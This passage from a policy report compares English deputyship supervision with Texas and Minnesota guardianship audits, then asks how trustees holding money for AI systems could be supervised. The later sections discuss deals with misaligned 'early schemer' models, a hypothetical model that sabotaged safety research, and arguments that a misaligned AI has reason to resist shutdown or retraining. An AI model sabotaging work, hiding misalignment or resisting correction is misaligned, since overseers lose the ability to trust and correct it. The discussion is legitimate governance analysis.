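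When the same court appoints and supervises a guardian, it doesn't have to hand the case over, and the judge may remember why she chose this guardian and what worried her at the time. But she is also reviewing her own choice, and if the guardian steals, she has to admit that she appointed a thief. The OPG doesn't choose the deputies it supervises, so it has no such stake in the appointment.

Judges are also independent of ministers, which matters if a government wants to cut costs or avoid bad news about supervision. It matters less for decisions to remove a deputy, since a judge makes those in England too.

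### What Texas auditors found

Most of the figures that come close to a test of American monitoring are from Texas. In 2019 the state set up a team of auditors to inspect how local courts handle guardianships. The auditors read every guardianship file in a county, look for missing papers and signs of abuse, and report to the local judge. Courts must take part if selected. The auditors cannot remove a guardian, but their office can report a judge to the State Commission on Judicial Conduct if it believes the judge's failure to act on a warning amounts to misconduct.

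Texas requires its statutory probate courts to employ an auditor, an investigator, a coordinator and an assistant. Other county courts have no such requirement and often rely on the county clerk's staff. In fiscal year 2021, guardians had not met the reporting rules in 13 per cent of cases in the statutory probate courts and 39 per cent in the other county courts, according to the Texas Office of Court Administration's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report* for that year.

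The office has published the same comparison every year since. The table shows the figures for 2022 alongside those from its annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Fiscal year | Courts without required staff: cases out of compliance | Courts with required staff: cases out of compliance | Courts with required staff in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 39% | 13% | Not given |
| 2022 | 34% | 17% | Not given |
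| 2023 | 41% | 9% | 2 |
| 2024 | 28% | 9% | 3 |
| 2025 | 21% | 26% | 1 |

The 2025 reversal means very little because it compares only two courts. In the previous four years, the courts with staff did better by 17 to 32 percentage points. The auditors mostly covered different counties each year, so these results are closer to four repeats of the study than to a trend over time.

This was still not an experiment, and the counties with statutory probate courts differ from the others in ways that could produce better paperwork even without an in-house auditor. Only 12 of the 254 counties have these courts, and most of the 12 are large and urban. Their judges specialise, and their guardians may be more likely to have lawyers who remind them about deadlines. Nonresponse was also a problem in the early years. By December 2021 the team had selected 216 counties but only 146 had responded, and counties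 that ignored the letter may well ignore late reports too. This is less of a concern now, because the team had reviewed 249 counties by 2025.

The files were in a worse state than the percentages show. In 2021 the auditors reviewed 14,159 cases and found that 1,042 people whose guardianships were still open had died. They also found an estate worth $17.8 million with a bond of $120,000, less than 1 per cent of its value.

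In 2025 the team returned to 22 counties that had ranked among the worst. Since the earlier inspections, compliance scores there had risen by an average of 11 per cent, according to the Texas Office of Court Administration, but 35 per cent of cases were still out of compliance. Courts had resolved 52 per cent of the cases that the auditors had marked for immediate attention.

Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because many of the worst-performing counties were likely having an unusually bad year. For example, if a county's only experienced clerk resigned just before the first inspection, its files would have looked terrible then and better the next time, whether or not the auditors had written a report. The team could have accounted for this by choosing at random which of the bad counties to revisit first and later comparing them with the ones still waiting.

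### Minnesota's auditors

In Minnesota, guardians, who oversee personal care, report to their local courts, but a statewide unit inside the court system audits conservators, who manage money. According to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Audit Programs* page, the unit audits every conservator's first yearly account. After that, it audits accounts above $10,000 at regular intervals and any others referred to it. A separate programme reviews the smaller accounts.

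If Helen Bell were her father's conservator in Minnesota, an auditor would write to her after the first year and ask for supporting documents. She would need to document the $600 boiler repair that never happened. She could forge an invoice, but that is a bigger step than typing a false figure into a form. In England, the OPG reviews her first report but may not ask for the invoice.

The unit has 17 staff, some of them part-time, for roughly 6,600 accounts a year, or about 390 each. They work independently of the judges and report their findings to the court, where they can give evidence. Auditors and judges work for the same institution, but the auditors investigate and the judges decide, which avoids the objection that judges must not investigate.

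The Minnesota Judicial Branch reports that in nearly 14 per cent of audited cases, auditors had concerns about losses, improper loans or spending, or a conservator mixing the person's money with someone else's. Conservators often repaid money after receiving an audit letter. The 14 per cent figure is undated, comes from the courts' own account of a programme they are proud of, and is not based on a random sample of cases.

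The Texas team, by contrast, reported 36 cases of possible abuse, fraud or exploitation in 2021, or 0.4 per cent of the 8,942 active guardianships it identified that year. Minnesota's rate is 35 times as high, surely at least partly because its category is much wider and includes sloppy bookkeeping. Minnesota's auditors also ask for supporting documents, while the Texas team mainly checked whether the right papers were in the file. An agency or court that looks harder will find more, so a low rate of detected abuse could mean honest guardians or cursory checks.

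The legislative auditors contrasted the conservator unit with the patchy supervision of guardians, and recommended that the legislature create a central body for guardianship too. They suggested a unit in the court administrator's office, a separate board within the judiciary, or an agency outside the courts. The last would be closest to the OPG. But the auditors had not evaluated conservatorship, so their report does not show that the central unit works better than local courts would.

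The courts agreed that more formal reviews of guardianships could help, but said they would need money and a change in the law. A later follow-up, the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Recommendation Updates*, lists systematic review as not implemented because of limited staff and resources. The courts had, however, fixed the delays in investigating complaints, which the OPG did not do in 2025 to 2026.

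### Is it the centralisation or the staff?

The OPG is both centralised and specialised, so its supporters can easily credit centralisation for what specialisation achieves. Evidence from Texas and from the history of England's system allows a rough attempt to separate the two effects. The table shows the proportion of yearly accounts that were missing.

| | Weak follow-up | Staff assigned to follow up |
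|---|---|---|
| Local courts | 41% (Texas courts without required staff, 2021) | 19% (Texas courts with required staff, 2021) |
| One national office | 40% (Public Trust Office, 1996-97) | 8% (Public Guardianship Office, 2005 study) |

The four figures come from different decades and legal systems, and the last one counts only accounts more than six months late in a sample of 108 cases, so the exact gaps between them mean little. But a central office can neglect supervision across the whole country. England already had a single national office in the 1990s, and it was no better at collecting accounts than Texas county courts that leave the work to the clerk.

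Both English figures also date from before 2007, so the big improvement in collecting accounts came before supervision left the court. Independence from the court can't have caused that improvement, though it may have helped in other ways.

Centralisation can make specialists affordable. In 2022 the Texas team found 9,950 active guardianships in 136 courts, an average of 73 per court. At Minnesota's rate of about 390 accounts for each member of staff, a court that size would need less than a fifth of one auditor's time. No county is going to hire an auditor for that, but a state can employ a team that serves many courts. Nebraska has a looser arrangement, in which experienced staff in quiet courts take on difficult reports for busy ones, and New Mexico's courts draw on the state auditor's expertise. On this evidence, it is important to have people whose job is to check, and a central body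 is one practical way to pay for them where caseloads are small.

Centralisation probably matters more for solicitors and companies with clients in many places. Even a well-staffed court won't know what a company like Matrix Deputies is doing with clients supervised by another court, unless the courts share their records.

### Fees, ministers and outside scrutiny

The OPG is funded by fees, and it reports that its income covered 103.4 per cent of its costs in 2025 to 2026. Most of its customers have no involvement with deputies. It received 1,589,500 applications to register powers of attorney that year, about 25 for every deputyship. It had expected a shortfall and set a tight budget, but received more applications than it had planned for. The money available for supervising deputies therefore depends partly on how many people apply to register powers of attorney.

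In the same year, the agency missed its target for reviewing reports and blamed staffing levels. It ran a surplus while people waited, but the extra income arrived during the year and new staff take time to train. Courts that rely on public money have funding problems too. One respondent to the 2020 American survey said that a court had stopped requiring yearly accounts for budget reasons and had only recently started again. Minnesota's complaints scheme for guardianship has depended on federal grants.

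As chief executive, the Public Guardian is personally responsible to the Lord Chancellor for how the agency runs and spends its money. An agency inside a ministry may be slow to publicize its failures or its need for more money.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* originally provided an outside check on this. A Public Guardian Board, which included at least one Court of Protection judge, reviewed how the Public Guardian did the job and reported to the Lord Chancellor. The government abolished the board in 2012, along with other public bodies. The OPG now has its own board with a non-executive chair, but that board helps steer the agency's modernisation as well as scrutinising the agency. The old board was not a strong check either, since it reported to the same minister as the Public Guardian. But its only role was to review the Public Guardian's work, and no body quite like it has replaced it.

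In 2014, a House of Lords select committee reviewed the whole Act and concluded that it was not working well in practice. Its main concern was that many people in health and social care did not understand the Act or follow it. The committee recommended that an independent body oversee the Act's implementation, but ministers preferred an advisory forum. Even the body the committee wanted would have had a much wider job than checking how the OPG reads deputies' reports.

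Auditors have been more useful on that question. The National Audit Office exposed the missing accounts of the 1990s, and its staff examined individual files for its 2005 report. The yearly audit of the OPG's accounts does not do this, because it checks the agency's money rather than P's. The OPG carried out the large 2014 review of supervision itself.

### What the published figures leave out

The Office of the Public Guardian lists 12 headline performance measures for 2025 to 2026. Eight measure speed, such as how quickly staff answer the phone or finish an investigation. The other four measure customer satisfaction, including how satisfied deputies are with the online reporting service. None tracks how much abuse the OPG prevented or missed, how much money P got back, or whether P was better off after a visit.

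Some of the OPG's figures are also unreliable, and even accurate national figures may not answer the question you care about. The OPG first reported closing 3,465 investigations in 2024 to 2025, then cut this by 15 per cent to 2,959 after finding that staff had counted older cases. The published outcome percentages were wrong as well. In the latest report, satisfaction with the online service for deputies is 80 per cent in the summary and 70 per cent in the section on supervision. To its credit, the OPG corrected the investigation count openly. Minnesota, by comparison, can't even say exactly how many people have guardians.

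The late reports in Minnesota and the dead people on file in Texas are public partly because outsiders read the courts' files. Minnesota's legislative auditors do not work for the courts, and the Texas team inspects courts that it does not run. Most recent information about English supervision comes from the OPG, which does the supervising, so the American failures do not show that England does better. A similar outside review of a random sample of OPG files might find few problems or many.

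The people under supervision differ too. Minnesota has about 5.8 million residents and 30,400 private guardianships, or roughly five for every thousand people. England and Wales have about one deputyship per thousand, and most of those are for managing money. English law lets carers and doctors make most everyday care decisions in P's best interests without an appointment, and many people have attorneys, whom nobody routinely supervises. In Minnesota, a judge told the auditors that some care facilities refuse to admit people without a guardian, even people who don't meet the legal test for having one. Minnesota's courts therefore supervise guardianships for many people who would never have had a deputy in England.

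For someone who never needed a guardian, the best result of supervision is an end to the guardianship, even if the guardian files perfect yearly reports. One of the Texas cases concerned a woman who had been under guardianship since 1994 although her only incapacity was that she could not lift heavy objects. A comparison based on late accounts would miss her case if her guardian filed on time.

Minnesota's courts have won a federal grant to try random audits of guardianships, in which staff will look for abuse, neglect and unmet needs. If the OPG had outside auditors apply the same checks to a random sample of deputyships, there would be at least one pair of figures worth comparing. The populations would still differ, so the auditors would have to match cases by things like age, diagnosis and estate size. They would also need to see bank statements and speak privately with each person who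 was able to.

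## Could this model supervise people who represent the interests of AI systems?

Several writers have proposed that people should hold money for AI systems or speak for them inside the companies that build them. These representatives would face many of the same temptations as deputies, because the AI system could not inspect the bank account or dismiss anyone. None of the proposals appears to mention English deputies or the OPG, so applying the English rules to them is this report's inference.

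### Why anyone wants a representative

One reason is moral. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that developers must consider the welfare of any AI system whose interests matter for its own sake. They don't claim to know whether today's systems qualify, but they point out that these systems, like infants and most animals, could not effectively defend any interests they had and would depend on human advocates. They recommend that at least the largest AI organisations designate someone to represent those interests. This might be only part of that person's job at first, but the role should gain funding and independence over time. They thought government regulation should come eventually, but that it was too early to call for it.

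Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has taken some steps in this direction. Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* reported that the company had hired Kyle Fish to investigate, among other things, how companies might protect any interests AI systems may have. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had an internal team for this and was saying publicly that it did not know whether Claude had any well-being. The team may do good work, but Anthropic employs it, as if Arthur Bell's care home employed the person who was supposed to protect him from it.

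The other reason is practical and doesn't depend on whether AI systems feel anything. A developer may train a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the model may hide this. The developer could offer it something in return for revealing its misalignment, but the model would have little reason to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, explains that developers control what a model sees and remembers, and often test it with invented situations. In one experiment that resembled a deal, the researchers did not follow through even when the model confessed. In a later one, Ryan Greenblatt offered a Claude model a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main promises, although the model had false information about its situation.

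Finnveden proposes three remedies. Developers would not deceive models about deals. They would choose a fixed phrase, an "honesty string", and never lie to a model when that phrase was present. They would also compensate models that harmed their own interests by helping, especially if someone had deceived them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* also discusses an honesty policy. A developer could adopt all three remedies without appointing a representative, but somebody would have to hold the compensation until the model could use it.

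### Trustees, trusted friends and companies

The proposal closest to deputyship is Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris published in June 2025. Because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot take a developer to court for breaking a promise, the developer would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for a particular AI. The foundation's trustees would represent that AI's interests, but could not do anything illegal or actively endanger humanity. They and the AI would decide together how to spend the money, for example on computing power or a charity. Most of it would stay in escrow until people could establish whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, which might take years. Stastny and colleagues want legal recourse against trustees who betray their mission, but they don't say who would watch for betrayal.

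A week later, Cleo Nardo posted *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* after a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. In this proposal, the developer signs ordinary contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. The developer must pay them if the AI does safe and useful work and would spend the money acceptably, and they can sue if the developer doesn't pay. They also promise the AI to spend the money as it asks, but nobody can enforce that promise.

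These people would be more like attorneys than deputies, since the AI would suggest them and nobody would supervise them. Using several people limits the damage that one can do. Suppose ten people hold £100,000 each, and each has a one in ten chance of breaking the promise. The expected loss is £100,000, the same as if one such person held the whole £1 million, but if they decide independently, the chance of losing everything falls from one in ten to one in ten billion. They might not decide independently, though, because several could change their minds at about the same time if public opinion turned against paying AI systems.

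Other writers would let AI systems act for themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026, first posted in 2024), Salib and Goldstein propose that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They argue that under present law a developer has good reason to shut down or retrain a misaligned system, and the system has good reason to resist. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A right not to be shut down would not solve this, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable.

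Trade might remove the incentive to attack, because both sides gain from each exchange and can keep trading. Suppose either side could seize £20 million by attacking, but would earn £2 million a year from trade. After ten years, each side would have earned as much from trade as from attacking, and it would earn more every year after that. The argument assumes that each side expects the trading to last and the other side to pay. Salib and Goldstein rely on courts to enforce these small bargains. Until courts will do that for an AI, a reliable human representative is a partial substitute.

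A third approach is to have the AI act through a company. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "A-corp", which humans would own but AI systems would run, using a secure digital certificate to authorise its actions. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes using a European limited company in a similar way. In both cases the AI would direct the spending, so a supervisor would mainly have to watch the AI rather than a person acting for it, and the English system offers little guidance on how to do that.

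The model is more useful where a person holds the money. Crawford (2026) writes in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that the old rule requiring a trust to have identifiable beneficiaries ensured that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. A trust for an AI companion has no such person. Crawford wants such trusts to have stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and a cap on their size.

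A cap on what AI systems could receive would have to be in place before anyone made them a promise. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) recounts that Leona Helmsley tried to leave $12 million to her dog, and a judge cut it to $2 million. A model trained on accounts of that case might reasonably discount any large offer, because a court could later reduce it.

### Is there anyone to represent?

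Many people think representing the interests of AI systems is a mistake. Temple Law School's *AI Welfare and the Law* quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, saying of AI, "I sort of believe it's a tool." *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, a 2026 newsletter, quotes the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis on the "staggering gulf" between how brains evolved and how people build AI systems. It also quotes Jeff Sebo, who thinks current systems are unlikely to be conscious but that the case for AI consciousness will become more plausible over time. If AI systems feel nothing, a welfare representative can only guess at wishes that don't exist. That would be a strong reason not to spend much on one, but it is a weaker objection to keeping promises to AI systems, because a believable promise may change what a model does whether or not it feels anything.

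Others object to giving AI systems legal status. Ehrett's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) points out that American tradition reserved rights such as freedom of speech for human beings. Move to Amend's *Statement on Personhood for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects constitutional rights for AI "in the strongest possible terms". *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of experts signed a letter against European legislators' suggestion that robots be given the status of "electronic persons", although that plan was mainly about who should pay for damage. These objections don't rule out a human trustee, who could hold money for an AI that the law still treats as a thing.

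The worry about human authority is harder to answer. Readers who commented on Weil's scheme argued that prominent researchers should not feel bound to a non-human entity, and that the models best at manipulating people would win the most. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how companion products with long memories and stable personalities can make users feel obligations that a designer can then exploit. A representative who talked to one model every week for years could easily come to feel such obligations.

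Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) raised the possibility that AI safety and AI welfare would tend to conflict, but also that contract and property rights could serve both. The conflict would be sharpest if a developer wanted to shut down a dangerous model and its representative went to court to prevent the shutdown. English law treats decisions about money and welfare as separate appointments, and a similar division could avoid this conflict by letting a representative control a fund but giving them no say over shutdown or retraining. But that would do little for people with moral concerns, since shutdown and retraining may matter far more to a model than anything money can buy.

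### A fund for Wren

Suppose a developer called Corvane promises its model, Wren, £1 million if Wren reveals any sabotage of the company's safety research. Wren reveals some, and Corvane pays the money to a foundation whose trustee, Daniel Osei, is to spend it on Wren's behalf. In the deal, Wren asked for computing time to work on mathematics and for donations to an animal charity.

The English test for appointing a deputy doesn't fit AI systems. The Court of Protection asks whether an impairment or disturbance of a person's mind or brain prevents them from making a decision. Wren might understand the fund's investments better than Daniel does, but it needs him because it can't legally own money or sue.

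The principle does apply here that a deputy should not owe the job to the person P needs protection from. Corvane should not choose Daniel, and he should declare any links to the company, just as Helen Bell had to tell the court about her circumstances. Letting Wren choose is a limited safeguard, because Corvane trained Wren and could have trained it to prefer Daniel. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI's consent does not reliably protect it when somebody has engineered that consent.

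The appointment also has to identify P, which is easy in Arthur's case but harder for an AI system. Arbel and colleagues imagine a model that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. Suppose Corvane runs 50,000 copies of Wren at once. The copy that made the deal stopped running an hour later, and next spring Corvane will replace them all with Wren 2. If every current copy is a separate P, each one's share of the fund is £20. Finnveden notes that a model working from one prompt may not want a copy with a very different prompt to represent it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might hold rights collectively.

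The foundation could define the beneficiary as one stored file of Wren's weights, the numbers set in training that define the model. Daniel would then know whose money he was spending. But lawyers can't settle whether the file is the right beneficiary by drafting a definition.

### What Daniel must do and report

Most of the Deputy Standards on money would need little change. Daniel should keep the fund separate from his own money, keep receipts and record his reasons for significant decisions.

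Wren's best interests are much harder to judge. Helen can consult her father's past wishes, his relatives and his doctor, and everyone agrees that a cold house is bad for him. Nobody knows whether running for longer is good for Wren, or whether anything is. The standards could instead require Daniel to follow the instructions Wren gave in the deal, unless they are illegal or dangerous. A supervisor could check whether he did, which would be enough to make the promise believable but would not show that the spending did Wren any good.

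Under the English rules on conflicts of interest, a deputy who wants to use her own firm should get three quotations. If only Corvane has Wren's weights, though, no other company can quote for running Wren. If Corvane charged £40,000 for computing time that would cost £25,000 elsewhere, it would get back £15,000 of its reward. The supervisor could compare the bill with the market price of similar computing, or the deal could fix the price in advance.

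Suppose the fund earns £40,000 in its first year and Daniel spends £76,000.

| Spending | Amount | Evidence a supervisor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time from Corvane | £40,000 | Invoice, and usage logs that only Corvane holds |
| Animal charity | £20,000 | Receipt from the charity |
| Daniel's fees | £12,000 | His time records |
| Storing Wren's weights | £2,000 | Invoice, and a test run of the stored file |
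| Bond premium | £2,000 | Certificate from the insurer |
| **Total** | **£76,000** | |

The closing balance should be £964,000, which the supervisor can check against a bank statement. Yearly accounts are probably the part of the English system that transfers best. In one respect they would work better than they do for Arthur, because a charity can confirm that it received a donation, but nobody can confirm who ate the food on a supermarket receipt. The computing bill has the same weakness as the receipt, because the supervisor can see how many hours Corvane charged for but can't tell whether the machines were running Wren or serving a paying customer.

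### Visiting a model

A Court of Protection visitor has a legal right to read P's care records and interview P in private. A visitor to Wren would need Corvane's permission to do either. Even then, the interview would run on Corvane's computers, so the company could record it or change Wren's instructions beforehand.

Anthropic's governance suggests how much access a developer might concede. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders with a role in running the company, though it does not represent Claude. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees can request information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may withhold some of it. A visitor on those terms might be refused the information that mattered.

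Even with full access, the visitor would have to decide how much to believe Wren. JD Supra's *When Science Fiction Becomes Enterprise Risk* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that the answer to a sum was 24, but training had mistakenly pushed it to give 48. When interviewed about such episodes, the model gave a detailed account of why they might amount to distress. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports that the same model raised concerns about its lack of memory or continuity in Anthropic's welfare assessment. Statements like these are worth recording, but if training can change a model's answer to a sum, it can presumably also change its answer to a question about how it is being treated.

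Unlike Arthur's visitor, Wren's could put the same question to a thousand fresh copies, none of which would remember the others. If 900 chose mathematics when she said she was studying AI welfare, but only 400 did when she said she was cutting costs, she would know that her wording was changing the answers. If all thousand gave the same answer whatever she said, Wren would be consistent, but Corvane could have trained it to be.

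A saved copy would help more. Bostrom and Shulman want developers to store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems, and think about 0.1 per cent of the systems' running costs might be a reasonable budget. They also suggest that earlier saved versions could approve or veto later changes. If the saved Wren asks for mathematics and the retrained Wren asks Daniel to give the money back to Corvane, the visitor has grounds to investigate the difference.

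The visitor could also be an AI. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an inspector with full access that reports any wrongdoing and then discards its memories to protect trade secrets. But the result could depend on which model does the inspecting. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests in which models had to design and run experiments that might harm another AI's welfare. Claude raised the most concerns with the user and did the most to protect the subjects, while Gemini showed almost no concern in that setting. Models also showed concern more often when the user described the work as AI welfare research than when the user called it safety research or gave no reason. Corvane should therefore choose neither the inspector nor its instructions.

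### Security and fees

A security bond against theft or mismanagement by Daniel would be fairly easy to arrange. At 2009 English rates, a £1 million bond cost £2,000 a year, though an insurer might charge more for an unfamiliar risk. The foundation could reduce the premium by giving Daniel access to only £80,000 a year and keeping the rest in escrow, much as a court can limit what Helen may withdraw.

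The bond would not protect Wren if Corvane never paid, which is the larger risk for most of the deal. Putting the money in escrow before Wren reveals anything would address that risk. Shorter deals would also help, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering deals that people can complete and verify soon, so that they don't depend on long-term promises. If Daniel spent the whole £1 million within a year, there would be far less to supervise.

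The English way of paying for supervision would work for Wren but not for most AI systems. Wren's fund could easily cover £320 a year. A representative who dealt only with how a developer treated its models would have no estate to charge, so taxpayers or developers would have to pay. A levy on developers seems fair, but its size would depend on who counts as P. At £320 per P, Corvane would owe £320 if Wren is one P and £16 million if there are 50,000.

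### Who could remove the trustee?

Suppose the accounts show that Daniel has paid his brother £30,000 for advice on mathematics. The OPG would take a deputy who did this to the Court of Protection. But the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* is about people, so neither the OPG nor that court has any authority over Daniel. Another court might hear a claim against him as a trustee if somebody with the right to sue brought one. Wren has no such right, and although Corvane might have one under its agreement with the foundation, it would have little reason to use it once it had the information it wanted.

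The foundation's rules could fill part of this gap by naming an independent enforcer who had the power to inspect the accounts, sue Daniel and replace him. The enforcer would do a job like the Public Guardian's, but by private agreement. The enforcer could demand Corvane's usage logs only if the original deal allowed it, so the time to ask for that would be before Wren revealed anything. Stastny and colleagues suggest the United States may not be the best place to set up such a foundation, but they don't name a better one.

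Somebody also has to take over when a trustee dies, resigns or is removed. The foundation could keep a list of replacements, much like the OPG's panel. A new trustee could recover the £30,000 and carry on with the donations. But if Corvane had deleted Wren's weights in the meantime and no other copy existed, a judge would have to decide what to do with money held for a beneficiary that the law had never recognised.
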